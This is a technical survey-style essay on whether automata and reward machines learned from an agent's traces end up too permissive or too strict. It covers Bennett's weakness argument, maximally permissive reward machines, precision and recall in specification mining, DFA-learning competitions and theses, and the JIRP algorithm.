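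The search is hard in theory. Bordais and Neider prove that a decision problem based on the smallest possible count is NP-complete, and the best known bound on the number of steps in the method of Roy and colleagues is exponential in n. But in Bordais and Neider's experiments, on 28 samples of about 1,000 successes drawn from small random DFAs, that method took at most about 20 steps. These experiments and the original ones on the same samples measured running time and the number of steps, but not how often the learned machine matched the one that generated the data.

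Roy and colleagues did make such a comparison for formulas of linear temporal logic, which describe tasks with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They took 12 patterns that are common in software specifications, generated 10,000 successes of length 10 from each, and learned formulas of size at most 10. A version of their solver-based method learned a formula at least as specific as the true pattern for 5 of the 12. A rival method, which generates artificial failures to steer the search, did so for 3.

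So even learners that aim for tightness often learn a formula that accepts something the true pattern rejects. Several features of the experiment may have contributed. The solver-based method compared formulas only on traces of up to 8 events, because the bound that would guarantee minimality is doubly exponential, and each run was limited to 1,000 seconds. Two of the 12 patterns, as written, also exceed the size limit, with 17 and 19 distinct subformulas. If a pattern fits within the limit and the search is exact, the learned formula can't be strictly looser than the pattern, but it can still be incomparable with it. The figures 5 and 3 don't separate strictly looser formulas from incomparable ones.

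The same study learned formulas from simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft. One was that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll, and another was that the aircraft either always glides or never glides. A learner that prefers loose tasks would not have produced either rule, because the data included no violations. But the data can't show whether the aircraft is unable to break these rules or just didn't break them on the recorded flights.

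### Reward machines that allow every plan

The case for looseness comes partly from researchers who write tasks instead of inferring them. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) starts from a planner, a program given a goal and a list of abstract actions with their preconditions and effects. The planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and a reward machine built from that sequence guides the agent through it.

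Their main example is building a bridge in CraftWorld, a grid world based on Minecraft. The agent can make a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed, or an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory. A *sequential plan* fixes one order, such as wood, grass, toolshed. A *partial-order plan* lets wood and grass come in either order, as long as both come before the toolshed. A machine built from either plan has no route to the goal through an iron bridge, even if the agent is standing next to the iron.

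Their alternative, the *maximally permissive reward machine*, combines all the partial-order plans for the goal. Its states record the sequence of planning stages so far. An event that continues any of the plans changes the machine's state, and any other event leaves it unchanged. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is the quickest one.

The main theorem is that, from every starting position, the best policy for the machine with all plans earns at least as much as the best policy for any single partial-order plan, which earns at least as much as the best policy for a single sequential plan. The proof is that any policy available under the stricter machine is also available under the more flexible one.

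The second comparison holds if the sequential plan is one of the orders that the partial-order plan permits, a condition that appears only in the proof. Otherwise, a sequential plan for the iron bridge can beat a partial-order plan for the rope bridge whenever iron is closer.

The theorem also assumes that all the machines come from the same planning domain, and it covers optimal policies but not how long the agent takes to learn them. A second theorem shows that the permissive machine yields the quickest way to reach the goal in the real environment if the domain is *adequate* for it, meaning that the quickest policy passes through all the events of at least one plan, in an order that the plan allows. If the planning domain doesn't include the fact that grass can make a bridge, no machine built from its plans will reward the agent for using grass.

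Varricchione and colleagues tested three tasks: build a bridge, fetch gold, and fetch either gold or a gem. For each task they made 10 maps of 41 by 41 cells and trained an agent on each map for 10 million steps per machine. In all three tasks, the agent with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than the agents with single-plan machines, but it learned more slowly, especially on the gold-or-gem task, which has the most plans.

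The comparison pools the results of all the single-plan machines, good and bad, so it doesn't show that the permissive machine beats the best single plan. On the one map described in detail, the agent with the permissive machine and the agent with the gem plan both fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent with a plan for gold by rope bridge took 63 steps, and one with a plan for gold by iron bridge still couldn't finish the task after training. The advantage of the permissive machine is that nobody has to know in advance which plan suits the map.

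By the definitions used here, though, this machine is not too permissive. Its planner checks that every plan reaches the goal, so the machine allows more than a single-plan machine without rewarding anything that fails the task. Single-plan machines are more restrictive than the true task, and adding plans removes the excess restriction. The results support loosening a learned task until it matches the true task, but provide no evidence for loosening it further.

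### Bennett's argument for the weakest hypothesis

Bennett argues that learning itself should favor looseness. In his formalism, a hypothesis is a set of facts, its *extension* is the set of all statements that include those facts, and its *weakness* is the size of that extension. A hypothesis that asserts less is weaker because more statements include its facts.

A valid hypothesis must permit exactly the correct decisions in the situations the learner has seen, so valid hypotheses can differ only in new situations. Suppose N decisions belong to new situations and a hypothesis permits w of them. Bennett counts 2ᴺ possible tasks, one for each set of decisions that might be correct, and the hypothesis generalises to 2ʷ of them. Its probability of generalising is therefore 2ʷ/2ᴺ. If N is 10, a hypothesis that permits 8 of the decisions has a probability of 1/4, and one that permits 5 has a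 probability of 1/32. By this count, the weakest valid hypothesis, meaning the one that permits the most decisions, is always the best choice.

The argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett (2024) defends this assumption in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that the environment is impartial because it determines only what exists and what doesn't, while a goal requires a further value judgement. This may suit a theory of all possible learners, but the people and programs that set tasks are not impartial. A task designer who makes the alarm fatal at the start usually makes it fatal later too. One such rule determines the labels of many traces, whereas under a uniform distribution over labels, each unseen trace is equally likely to be labelled either way, independently of the others.

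The count of 2ʷ includes every task whose correct decisions all lie within what the hypothesis permits, even if the hypothesis also permits wrong ones. This is a more serious problem, because the same paper defines generalising as permitting exactly the correct decisions. For any given set of new situations, only one of the 2ᴺ sets of correct decisions matches a given hypothesis exactly, so a weak hypothesis and a strong one are equally likely to be right. Weakness has an advantage in the proof only because the proof does not penalise wrong permissions. By the same count, a DFA that accepts every unseen trace would generalise with probability 1.

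The experiments are better evidence because they required an exact match. Bennett generated four-bit binary addition and multiplication problems, showed a program some of the 16 possible cases, and compared the weakest valid hypothesis with the shortest one. The table gives the share of trials in which each hypothesis recovered all 16 cases.

| Cases shown | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
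| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did better than the shortest one throughout, though the difference for addition with 6 cases is well within the margin of error. No trial included the tightest hypothesis. For every case shown, a valid hypothesis also had to rule out all the wrong answers, so the program had the equivalent of failures as well as successes. The experiment shows that among hypotheses that fit labelled data, weakness is a better guide than length, at least for arithmetic.

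That result is also relevant to state counts, because the number of states is a property of form. Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of form and generalisation a property of function, and that without a fixed vocabulary every behaviour has an equally short description. In the counts for the key-door-alarm task, most of the smallest machines were neither more nor less permissive than the true one, so minimising states is not a way to get the loosest task that fits.

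### Where the two preferences part

The two sides start from different data. The size principle assumes that successes are random draws from the task. Language-minimal learning requires only that every success turns up eventually, but even that fails when an agent has settled on one route. Bennett's learner has labelled situations, and the planner of Varricchione and colleagues has no sample. If the sample has no failures, a preference for looseness selects the one-state machine that accepts everything. If failures are plentiful and informative, they already limit how loose a task can be, so a preference for tightness adds less.

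A planner that can test whether a sequence of actions produces a bridge can safely permit every sequence that does. A learner that sees only traces can't run this test. It may know that kd succeeded without knowing whether the key mattered. The maximally permissive reward machine permits only what the planner has shown to work, so it is not a precedent for a learner that permits everything that hasn't failed.

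The remaining difference is about how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Let p be the probability that an unseen order of events is really allowed, A the loss from wrongly permitting it, and B the loss from wrongly forbidding it. The expected loss is (1 − p)A for permitting it and pB for forbidding it, so the learner should permit it when p is greater than A/(A + B). If the losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If wrongly permitting an order causes no loss, as in Bennett's count, the learner should permit any order that has some chance of being allowed.

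On the gold-or-gem map, the threshold depends heavily on how many steps a ban adds. Suppose that a wrong permission leads the agent into an unmarked trap, so that it uses up its limit of 1,000 steps instead of finishing in 60, a loss of 940 steps. If a ban sends the agent to the rope bridge instead of the gem, it adds only 3 steps, so the learner should permit the unseen order only if p is above 99.7 per cent. If the ban leaves only a plan that the agent can't complete, the agent also loses 940 steps, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

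The drawbacks of tight and loose tasks are different again when a person reads the learned task to understand a system, as Roy and colleagues intend. A machine that is too tight is then more useful than one that accepts everything, even though it may include rules the system doesn't follow, such as the one about gliding.

The threshold applies to each unseen transition separately. A single machine could ignore a bell that the agent has never rung and forbid an alarm that the agent has never tripped, if the learner had some reason to treat the alarm as more dangerous. A preference for tightness or weakness can't make this distinction, because both rank whole languages and count a trace with a bell the same as a trace with an alarm.

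## Which way learned automata err in experiments

A wrong permission and a wrong ban can have very different consequences, so it matters which mistake learners make more often. An experiment can show this only if it reports the rates of both *false acceptances*, where the learned machine accepts a trace that the true task rejects, and *false rejections*, where it rejects a trace that the true task accepts. Many experiments report only overall accuracy, which combines the two. A machine that is right on 80 per cent of a balanced test set might make all its mistakes by accepting 40 per cent of the forbidden traces, or all of them by rejecting 40 per cent of the allowed ones.

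### Precision and recall in specification mining

Software engineers have a standard way to separate the two errors in specification mining, where a program infers a state machine from recorded calls to a software library. Mining is useful because, as Krka, Brun and Medvidovic explain in *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*, documentation often describes each method of a library but not how the methods should interact, which leads programmers to misuse the library. A mined machine can let misuse pass because it is too loose, or raise false alarms because it is too strict.

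In 2006 David Lo and Siau-Cheng Khoo proposed testing miners against a known reference automaton. *Precision* is the share of the mined machine's traces that the reference accepts, and *recall* is the share of the reference's traces that the mined machine accepts. Low precision means the mined machine is too loose, and low recall means it is too strict.

Many miners are based on k-tails, which Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published in 1972. It starts from the prefix tree and merges all states that have the same accepted continuations up to a length K, which the user chooses. K is capitalized here because k already stands for the key.

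Suppose that the agent succeeded with kd, dkd and kkd, and that an attempt ends at its first success. The true task then consists of any number of d's, at least one k, and a final d. Six such traces have four events or fewer. The table gives the result for each K, with precision and recall calculated over traces of up to four events. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

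| K | States | What the mined machine accepts | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | Any mix of k's and d's that ends in d | 40% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | Any number of d's, one or more k's, then d | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | Any number of d's, one or two k's, then d | 100% | 83% |
| 3 | 5 | Only the three recorded traces | 100% | 50% |

For K = 0 and K = 2, the machine has two transitions from one state on the same event, and it accepts a trace if either route succeeds.

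The trend from loose to strict holds beyond this example. Two states that share all continuations of up to K + 1 events also share those of up to K. The machine for K is therefore a quotient of the machine for K + 1, and by the merging theorem it accepts everything the larger one accepts. Lowering K never adds states or removes an accepted trace. Within this series of machines, then, fewer states mean a looser task, and the user's choice of K determines which machine the miner produces.

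Later miners added conditions on data, such as "this call is allowed only if the file is open". Lo, Leonardo Mariani and Mauro Santoro compared such miners with those that learn plain automata in 2012 and found that the added conditions do not necessarily improve performance. This is plausible because adding a condition to a fixed automaton can only remove traces, which raises precision if those traces were wrong and lowers recall if they were right.

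### Tools whose settings decide the error

The clearest report of over-general automata in reinforcement learning comes from Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019), whose DeepSynth method infers an automaton from an agent's exploration and uses it to guide the agent further. For comparison, they ran MINT, which offers several state-merging methods, on traces from seven crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like world. Depending on the settings, MINT's models were either too large or over-generalised, in extreme cases to a single state.

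| Task | States in the true task | DeepSynth's learner | Smallest MINT model that best fit the traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 49 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The comparison includes sizes but no error rates. A 49-state model may well be too strict, but its size alone doesn't establish that. Roy and colleagues' 5-of-12 result for temporal formulas has a similar limitation.

DeepSynth treats every trace as accepted, so minimizing states alone would give a one-state machine. Its learner does minimize states, but it gets larger machines because it also excludes any sequence of l transitions that never appears in the traces, with l set to 2 in the experiments.

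The effect of l is easy to see if the traces are kd and dkd and the check covers every stretch of the machine:

- With l = 1, a single state with loops on k and d passes, and the machine allows any order.
- With l = 2, the machine may not contain kk or dd, because neither pair occurs in the traces. The smallest machine that passes has three states and requires k and d to alternate, so it rejects kkd, which the true task accepts.

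Raising l by one changes the error from too loose to too strict, even though the learner minimizes the number of states in both cases. In the 22 benchmarks that Hasanbeig and colleagues report, the learned automaton was the same size as the true one in 17 and larger in 5.

Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer (2017) show more cleanly, in *Human in the Loop*, how a setting can cause an error. They drew 1,000 sequences from a known Mealy machine and tried to recover it with the state-merging tool FlexFringe. The first run over-generalised. Two of its merges had a score of zero, meaning the data neither supported nor contradicted them. When they restarted and refused any merge scoring below 10, the tool recovered the correct machine. The target, traces and algorithm were the same in both runs, so the missing threshold caused the error. However, a Mealy machine that over-generalises is not necessarily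 too permissive.

Changing the settings can also turn one algorithm into another. According to von Berg and Aichernig, adding a score in a few lines of code turns RPNI into EDSM in the AALpy library.

The default for missing transitions can decide whether a learner finds the right task. Radu (2025), in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a task whose only accepted trace is a single event. An exact solver and EDSM both learn it from two labelled traces, the event itself (accepted) and the empty trace (rejected). They succeed because Radu assumes that missing transitions lead to a rejecting sink. If the DFA had to be complete and the alphabet contained only that event, two machines with two states would fit the sample. One accepts any odd number of events and the other accepts any positive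 number, so both are too permissive.

### A balanced score and a lopsided vote

The STAMINA competition, which Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012), in *STAMINA*, describe, asked contestants to infer models of software from labelled traces. The organisers generated 100 training sets from random machines of about 50 states, with between 2 and 50 possible events and four levels of sparsity. They ranked entries by a balanced score, for which Chirov (2025), in *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, gives the formula:

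Score = 2 × SE × SP / (SE + SP)

Sensitivity (SE) is the share of allowed test traces that the model accepts, and specificity (SP) is the share of forbidden test traces that it rejects. A model that accepts everything has an SP of 0, one that rejects everything has an SE of 0, and both score 0. An imbalance between SE and SP therefore lowers the score, but the score doesn't indicate whether the model accepts too much or too little, because SE and SP are interchangeable in the formula. A model that scores 0.60 might accept every allowed trace and 57 per cent of the forbidden ones, or reject every forbidden trace and 57 per cent of the allowed ones.

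The winning program, DFASAT, gives a better clue. Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer built it to run EDSM for a while and then pass the partly merged machine to an exact solver. According to Chirov, they added several techniques because this combination wasn't enough, and two of those techniques affect the direction of error:

- EDSM tended to merge states whose outgoing events had nothing in common, which gave the model a very different language. DFASAT therefore refused any merge that would give an established state a new event on the way to acceptance. This rule can only make the model stricter.
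- Sparse data made it unlikely that any one machine was right. DFASAT therefore generated many good solutions and accepted a trace if at least 10 per cent of them accepted it.

A neutral vote would require half of the machines to accept. Lowering the threshold to a tenth removes false rejections but adds false acceptances, and this trade improves a balanced score mainly if the machines reject too much. The winning entry's low threshold therefore suggests that its machines were too strict, even though a solver had minimised them. The likely causes are the rule against new events and the sparse data. With 50 possible events, a sample can easily miss transitions that the true machine allows.

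### Whether smaller machines predict better

A smaller machine could classify unseen traces more accurately without a bias toward accepting or rejecting them. The Abbadingo competition was the first large-scale test of learners' accuracy on unseen strings, though the contestants used heuristic methods. To solve a problem, they had to label 1,800 unseen strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and they solved 9 of the 12 problems.

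Afterwards Lang and colleagues ran an early version of EDSM and an older merging algorithm on 100 new random instances of each problem. For targets of about 64 states, the median error rates were:

| Training strings | Older algorithm | EDSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,456 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 3,478 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2,499 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 1,521 | 48% | 48% |

EDSM went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing when the number of strings fell by about 40 per cent. Lang and colleagues attribute such failures to a snowball effect, in which one wrong merge wrongly constrains later ones. The targets' labels came from coin flips, so we can't tell from the error rates whether the learned automata lean toward one label. But EDSM merged states in the same way throughout, so the amount of data can matter more than the preference for small machines.

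EDSM is still a common baseline, and exact solvers now make it possible to compare its automata with smaller ones. Several 2025 bachelor's theses from Delft made this comparison on STAMINA-type data. They are student projects run on modest hardware, so their numbers are suggestive at best.

Hristodorescu (2025), in *DFA Learning*, used five target sizes from 9 to 13 states, with half of the states accepting and equal numbers of accepted and rejected traces. EDSM trained on all the training data and reached an average accuracy of 80.6 per cent. An exact solver found minimal machines from only part of the data:

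- With half of the training traces, accuracy was between 93.8 and 97 per cent, depending on how Hristodorescu selected the traces.
- With a quarter of the traces, it was between 59.9 and 68.5 per cent.

Minimal machines predicted much better than EDSM's when they had enough data, and worse when they didn't. For a 9-state target, a quarter of the training set is about 32 traces, and many wrong machines are consistent with a sample that small. EDSM's average depends heavily on the 11-state targets, where it scored 97.6 per cent, against 74 to 79.4 per cent on the other sizes. With balanced labels, an accuracy of 80.6 per cent means that the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to about 39 per cent, but the thesis doesn't report the two rates separately.

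Chirov tested a combination like DFASAT's, without its extra techniques, on 20 of the STAMINA training sets. The solver reduced the average machine size from 50.2 states to 48.0, and the average balanced score went from 0.598 to 0.595. The balanced score rose on eight sets, fell on eight and stayed the same on four.

A reduction of two states is a weak test, but Chirov's repeated runs on one training set matter for any study of minimal machines. The combination first scored 0.44 on that set, well below EDSM's 0.56, then scored 0.53, 0.50 and 0.54 in three more runs. The solver used several threads, so repeated runs could return different machines. On this set, which machine the solver happened to return changed the score by far more than the small loss of states did on average.

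Pieters's 2025 thesis, *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data*, comes closest to testing the effect of the mix of accepted and rejected traces. Pieters generated 100 groups of three machines, each with ten states and two events. The machines in a group differed only in whether they had two, five or eight accepting states. Pieters drew 100 traces from each machine, with the share of accepted traces equal to the share of accepting states, and used a solver to find a minimal machine for them. The table adds the accuracy of a rule that always predicts the more common label.

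| Accepting states | Accepted traces | Accuracy of the minimal machine | Accuracy of the trivial rule | Average trace length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 68.2% | 80% | 20.7 |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 9.6 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 83.8% | 80% | 5.6 |

Pieters measured only overall accuracy, but the first row still implies a minimum number of false acceptances. The machines were wrong on 31.8 of every 100 test traces. Only 20 of every 100 were accepted traces, so at most 20 of the errors were false rejections. At least 11.8 were false acceptances, or about 15 per cent of all rejected traces. The minimal machines made a substantial number of permissive errors even though rejected traces outnumbered accepted ones by four to one. Their error rate on accepted traces may have been even higher. The other two rows don't imply a minimum number of false acceptances.

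Comparing the first and last rows also tests the label-swap symmetry. Complementing a random machine with two accepting states gives a random machine with eight, so the accuracies should have matched if the sampling and the solver had treated the two labels alike. They differ by more than 15 percentage points, and state count can't explain the gap because all the targets had ten states.

The sampling procedure can probably affect which way learned automata err. As in STAMINA, it produces an accepted trace by a random walk through the target that can stop only at an accepting state, so the walks are long when accepting states are rare. It makes rejected traces by inserting, deleting or replacing events in accepted ones, usually a few at a time. A rejected trace is therefore a slightly altered success rather than an independent attempt at the task. An agent that breaks a rule and then carries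 on would produce quite different data.

Pieters also found that 11 of the 84 learned machines that labelled every test trace correctly had a different language from the target. The test traces can't show which way those 11 erred, but comparing each machine directly with its target would.

### Varying the number of states and nothing else

None of these experiments varies state count alone. DeepSynth's comparison also changes the algorithm, and Hristodorescu's changes the algorithm and the amount of data. In k-tails, the number of states follows from K.

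The table uses the earlier task of pressing a button exactly once, with a sample of zero, one and two presses. For each number of states, it covers every complete DFA that fits the sample and needs exactly that many. The last column gives the average share of traces with three to eight presses that these DFAs wrongly accept.

| States | Machines that fit | Wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
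| 3 | 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 10 | 48% |

The true task has three states, and the average error is lowest at that size. The smallest machine is too permissive, but machines with more than three states have about as much error or more. With spare states, a machine can label unseen traces either way, so the accuracy of a randomly chosen large machine on those traces approaches 50%.

All the errors in this example are permissive because the sample already contains the task's only success. Swapping the labels gives the opposite task, which has the same error rates in the restrictive direction.

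A full experiment would need targets on which both false acceptances and false rejections can occur. It would have to vary the share of violating traces, the mix of prohibitions and goals, the default for missing transitions, and, with the targets fixed, the number of states in the learned machines. For each sample, the experimenter would compare the smallest machines with those that have one, two and three more states, and measure the two kinds of error separately at each size. Exact solvers would remain practical at ten states and about 100 traces, the scale of the Delft theses.

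Drawing from all the machines of each size is essential, because Chirov's repeated runs show how much can depend on which one a solver happens to return. It is also the hardest step, because a solver's successive answers are not a uniform sample and the number of machines grows very quickly with size.

If false acceptances fall steadily as states are added, whatever the share of violating traces and for both prohibitions and goals, then preferring fewer states itself biases learning toward permissive tasks. Otherwise, the bias comes from the data, the kind of task or the default.

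## When interaction exposes a task that is too loose

Most of the samples so far were fixed in advance. An agent that keeps acting adds to its own sample, and Xu and colleagues built their algorithm around this. They call it JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies, and it repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes an attempt, guided by its current reward machine. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.
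2. The algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with those the machine gives for the same events.
3. If they differ anywhere, it stores the trace. If they agree, it discards the trace.
4. After storing a trace, it infers a smallest machine that fits every stored trace, resets the value estimates and starts again.

Suppose the agent faces the key-door-alarm task in short attempts, and its first machine has one state and always gives 0. The agent wanders until it fetches the key and opens the door. It receives 0, 1 where the machine gives 0, 0, so the algorithm stores the trace kd. The smallest machine that fits now has one state and gives 1 for every d. When the agent tries the door without the key, it receives 0 where the machine gives 1, so the algorithm stores d as well. The smallest machines that fit both traces are the 256 two-state machines counted earlier, all of which give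 a reward somewhere that the true task doesn't.

### Which mistakes the agent runs into

What happens next depends on which wrong machine the solver returns, because the agent tends to test some errors and avoid others.

| Error in the machine | Shortest attempt that contradicts it | When the agent has a reason to make that attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The door pays again after success | kdd or kdkd | Whenever attempts continue after success |
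| The alarm pays 1 if the agent holds the key | kx | If the alarm is nearer than the door |
| The alarm works as a key | xd | If the alarm is nearer than the key |
| The alarm has no effect | xkd | If the route past the alarm is shorter |
| Trying the door without the key ruins the attempt | dkd | Never |

The first four machines give too much reward, and the last gives too little. An agent seeks reward, so it tends to go where a machine gives too much, and it avoids anything the machine treats as disastrous.

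The machine's wrong rewards attract the agent less than this suggests, because JIRP uses the machine's rewards only for machine states the agent is *not* in. A one-state machine has no other states, so its wrong rewards never attract the agent. The one-state machine above failed only because the agent happened to reach the door without the key.

Random exploration therefore has to supply the first step even when the machine gives too much reward, but a single step is often enough. In the machine where the alarm works as a key, if the agent trips the alarm by chance, the machine moves to the state "key", and the value estimates for that state lead the agent to the door. The agent gets a reward of 0 there, but the machine gives 1, so the algorithm stores the trace.

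If the machine treats an early try at the door as fatal, the agent has to complete the whole of dkd by chance. After the first d the machine is in a dead state, where no action looks better than any other. If the key is six steps away, the door is six steps back and the agent moves at random in four directions, a given 12-step route has one chance in about 17 million. There are many routes, and long attempts allow many tries, so the real odds are better than that, but the agent gets no help from its machine. (This and the other calculations on the key-door-alarm task are original.)

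If the alarm is off the agent's usual route, the agent also has no particular reason to test a machine that ignores the alarm. The agent still earns its reward, and the missing prohibition stays hidden until it trips the alarm on a random detour and then does everything else right.

Interaction does correct loose machines, but only after the agent commits the violation. That is harmless in a grid world, but it means that a coffee agent that must not break decorations has to break at least one first.

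Two details of the algorithm can raise the number of violations. The faster version that Xu and colleagues used in their experiments infers a new machine only every 30 or 100 attempts, so the agent can repeat a violation many times before the machine changes. The algorithm also discards traces that agree with the current machine. Suppose the solver happens to return a machine in which the alarm is fatal. If the agent then trips the alarm and earns nothing, as expected, the algorithm discards the trace. If an unrelated trace later forces a new inference, the solver may return a machine that ignores the alarm, and the agent has to trip it again.

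### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 in the limit of infinitely many attempts, JIRP learns an optimal policy and a machine that gives the right rewards on every trace the environment allows. The argument resembles the earlier one about an informant. If the rewards come from a finite set, only finitely many machines are as small as the true one, and each stored trace rules one out for good, so the algorithm eventually settles on a machine. If that machine were wrong on some possible trace, it would also be wrong on a fairly short one. An agent that sometimes acts at random eventually produces every short trace, so it would find the error.

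The fewest-states rule is there to keep the number of candidates finite. The proof doesn't assume that a smallest machine is a good guess, and the intermediate machines can be very loose.

"Short" means at most 2^(|M|+1)(|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. Each attempt must be allowed to run at least that long. With 10 environment states and 3 machine states, the bound is 2¹¹ × 4 − 1 = 8,191 steps. It grows exponentially with |M| because different environment states can produce the same events. To work out which event sequences are possible, the proof tracks the set of environment states the agent might be in, and there are 2^|M| such sets.

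The office grid in the experiments has 9 × 12 cells. If each cell is one environment state, the bound is above 10³³ steps even for a three-state machine, but the attempts lasted 1,000 steps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so attempts much shorter than the bound may be enough, though the theorem doesn't cover them.

The experiments also used the merging heuristic RPNI-RM in place of an exact solver. RPNI-RM doesn't always return a smallest machine, so its machines can be larger than the true one, and the argument from a finite list of candidates no longer works. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails here but report that the policies usually converged anyway.

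### Traces the environment never produces

In one of these experiments, a car has to drive from A to B through a residential area. It must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches B without breaking a rule and 0 otherwise. The true machine has four states: driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road, and a sink for rule-breaking.

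With attempts of 100 steps, JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. Two standard methods, including Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred, still earned close to zero reward after as many as two million. In the run that Xu and colleagues present, the final machine differed from the true one, but they state that the two agree on every trace the environment allows, so no drive through this neighbourhood could distinguish them.

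Suppose we change the key-door-alarm task slightly by putting the alarm in the room behind the door, so the agent can trip it only after opening the door with the key. Suppose we also start from the correct three-state machine and leave the alarm transitions from the states "start" and "key" unspecified. Each of the two transitions has three possible targets and two possible rewards, which makes 36 machines. All 36 give the right rewards on every possible trace. One is the true task, and the other 35 reward some trace with an early alarm.

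If the owner then moves the alarm to the entrance, traces such as xkd become possible and the 35 machines are wrong in practice. If JIRP is still running, the agent will discover this by tripping the alarm. But someone may have stopped the learning and kept the machine for reuse, since a reward machine's structure can help an agent transfer what it has learned to related tasks. An agent that trains in the new building on the machine's own rewards will never see them contradicted.

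This looseness is fairly mild, since the task was right for the environment in which the agent learned it. But it means that even a machine with a convergence proof can lack a prohibition that a person would take for granted.

### When acting brings no correction

A learner that has only a fixed set of successful demonstrations never attempts the task itself, so it gets no evidence when its automaton is too loose.

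Interaction also fails to expose a loose task if the reward doesn't reflect the prohibition. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key whether or not the alarm has gone off, but the building's owner objects to the alarm being tripped. The agent could trip it a thousand times without producing a trace that contradicts a machine that ignores alarms. JIRP would still converge as the theorem guarantees, because that machine encodes the reward function correctly. The mistake is in the reward function itself, so the learner can't find it by comparing rewards.

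The prohibition has to come from some other signal. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always learns for certain whether an attempt ended in success or a dead end, and suggest that a human supervisor could judge this. A dead end gives a reward of −1. If the supervisor counts tripping an alarm as a dead end, the missing prohibition shows up the first time the agent trips one.

### Evidence from an agent's choices

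The behaviour of an agent that already knows the task can also reveal a prohibition. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study an observer who knows the environment, the events and the agent's policy, but sees neither the rewards nor the states of the reward machine. The policy gives the probability of each action at each position after each history of events.

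The agent in their setting maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it prefers better actions but never rules out the others. When its choice of action makes no difference, it picks uniformly at random.

The method uses the fact that the agent's action probabilities depend only on its position and the state of its reward machine. If two histories end at the same position but the agent's action probabilities differ, the histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories is a constraint on the machine.

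On the key-door-alarm task, an agent without the key heads for the key and an agent with it heads for the door, and this difference separates "start" from "key". After an alarm the agent has nothing left to gain and moves at random, so the constraints also separate the state after an alarm from the other two. A learner that sees only 0/1 rewards needs a trace such as xkd to separate that state, but here the agent's first step after the alarm can be enough.

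A solver then looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints, and a second stage finds rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. A forbidden event that incurs a penalty but has no lasting effect needs no machine state. The penalty appears in the second stage's rewards, because the agent avoids the event.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S|u² events are enough to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. Shorter histories can be enough in practice. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order in a grid of 16 cells. With u = 4, the formula gives 256 events, but histories of up to 6 events ruled out all but six machines, each of which was the true machine with its states renamed.

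The last example, whose result is the most relevant to small machines, has a forbidden event. A robot has to stack three blocks in configuration a and then in b, without passing through configuration d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states, including one end state for success and one for failure. The robot's actions no longer matter in either end state, so it acts at random in both, and no pair of histories separates them.

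- With up to four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the constraints.
- With up to three, only one did, apart from renaming.

The true machine with its two end states merged satisfies the same constraints, so it must be the three-state machine that the solver found. This smaller machine still keeps the prohibition in one sense, since d leads to a state from which nothing more can be gained. The second stage can then fit rewards that make entering that state through b worth much more than entering it through d. The solver could use a fourth state for any pattern that the robot's behaviour didn't rule out, and the extra state added ambiguity but no information about d.

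The assumption that the observer knows the exact policy is strong, though. A real observer would have to estimate the policy from a finite number of attempts, and Shehab and colleagues leave the effect of that estimation to future work. Their agent takes every action with some probability, so it occasionally trips the alarm, but a skilled agent would do so rarely. The evidence about the alarm would come from those few attempts, so the agent still has to commit the violation, even though the learner no longer does.

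### Asking about the right histories

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also take away the events, so the observer sees only sequences of positions. The solver has to work out which positions count as the same event while it infers the machine. The method uses the same kind of evidence. If two trajectories end in the same position but lead to different action choices, they must have reached different machine states.

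The difficulty is that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and most of them tell the observer nothing new. The method therefore chooses which ones to ask about:

1. Solve the problem for short trajectories, which leaves many candidate machines, and draw a sample of them.
2. Generate pairs of slightly longer trajectories that end in the same place.
3. Score each pair by how evenly it divides the sampled candidates. If 50 out of 100 candidates put the two trajectories in the same machine state and 50 put them in different states, the score is 50. If the split is 90 to 10, the score is 10.
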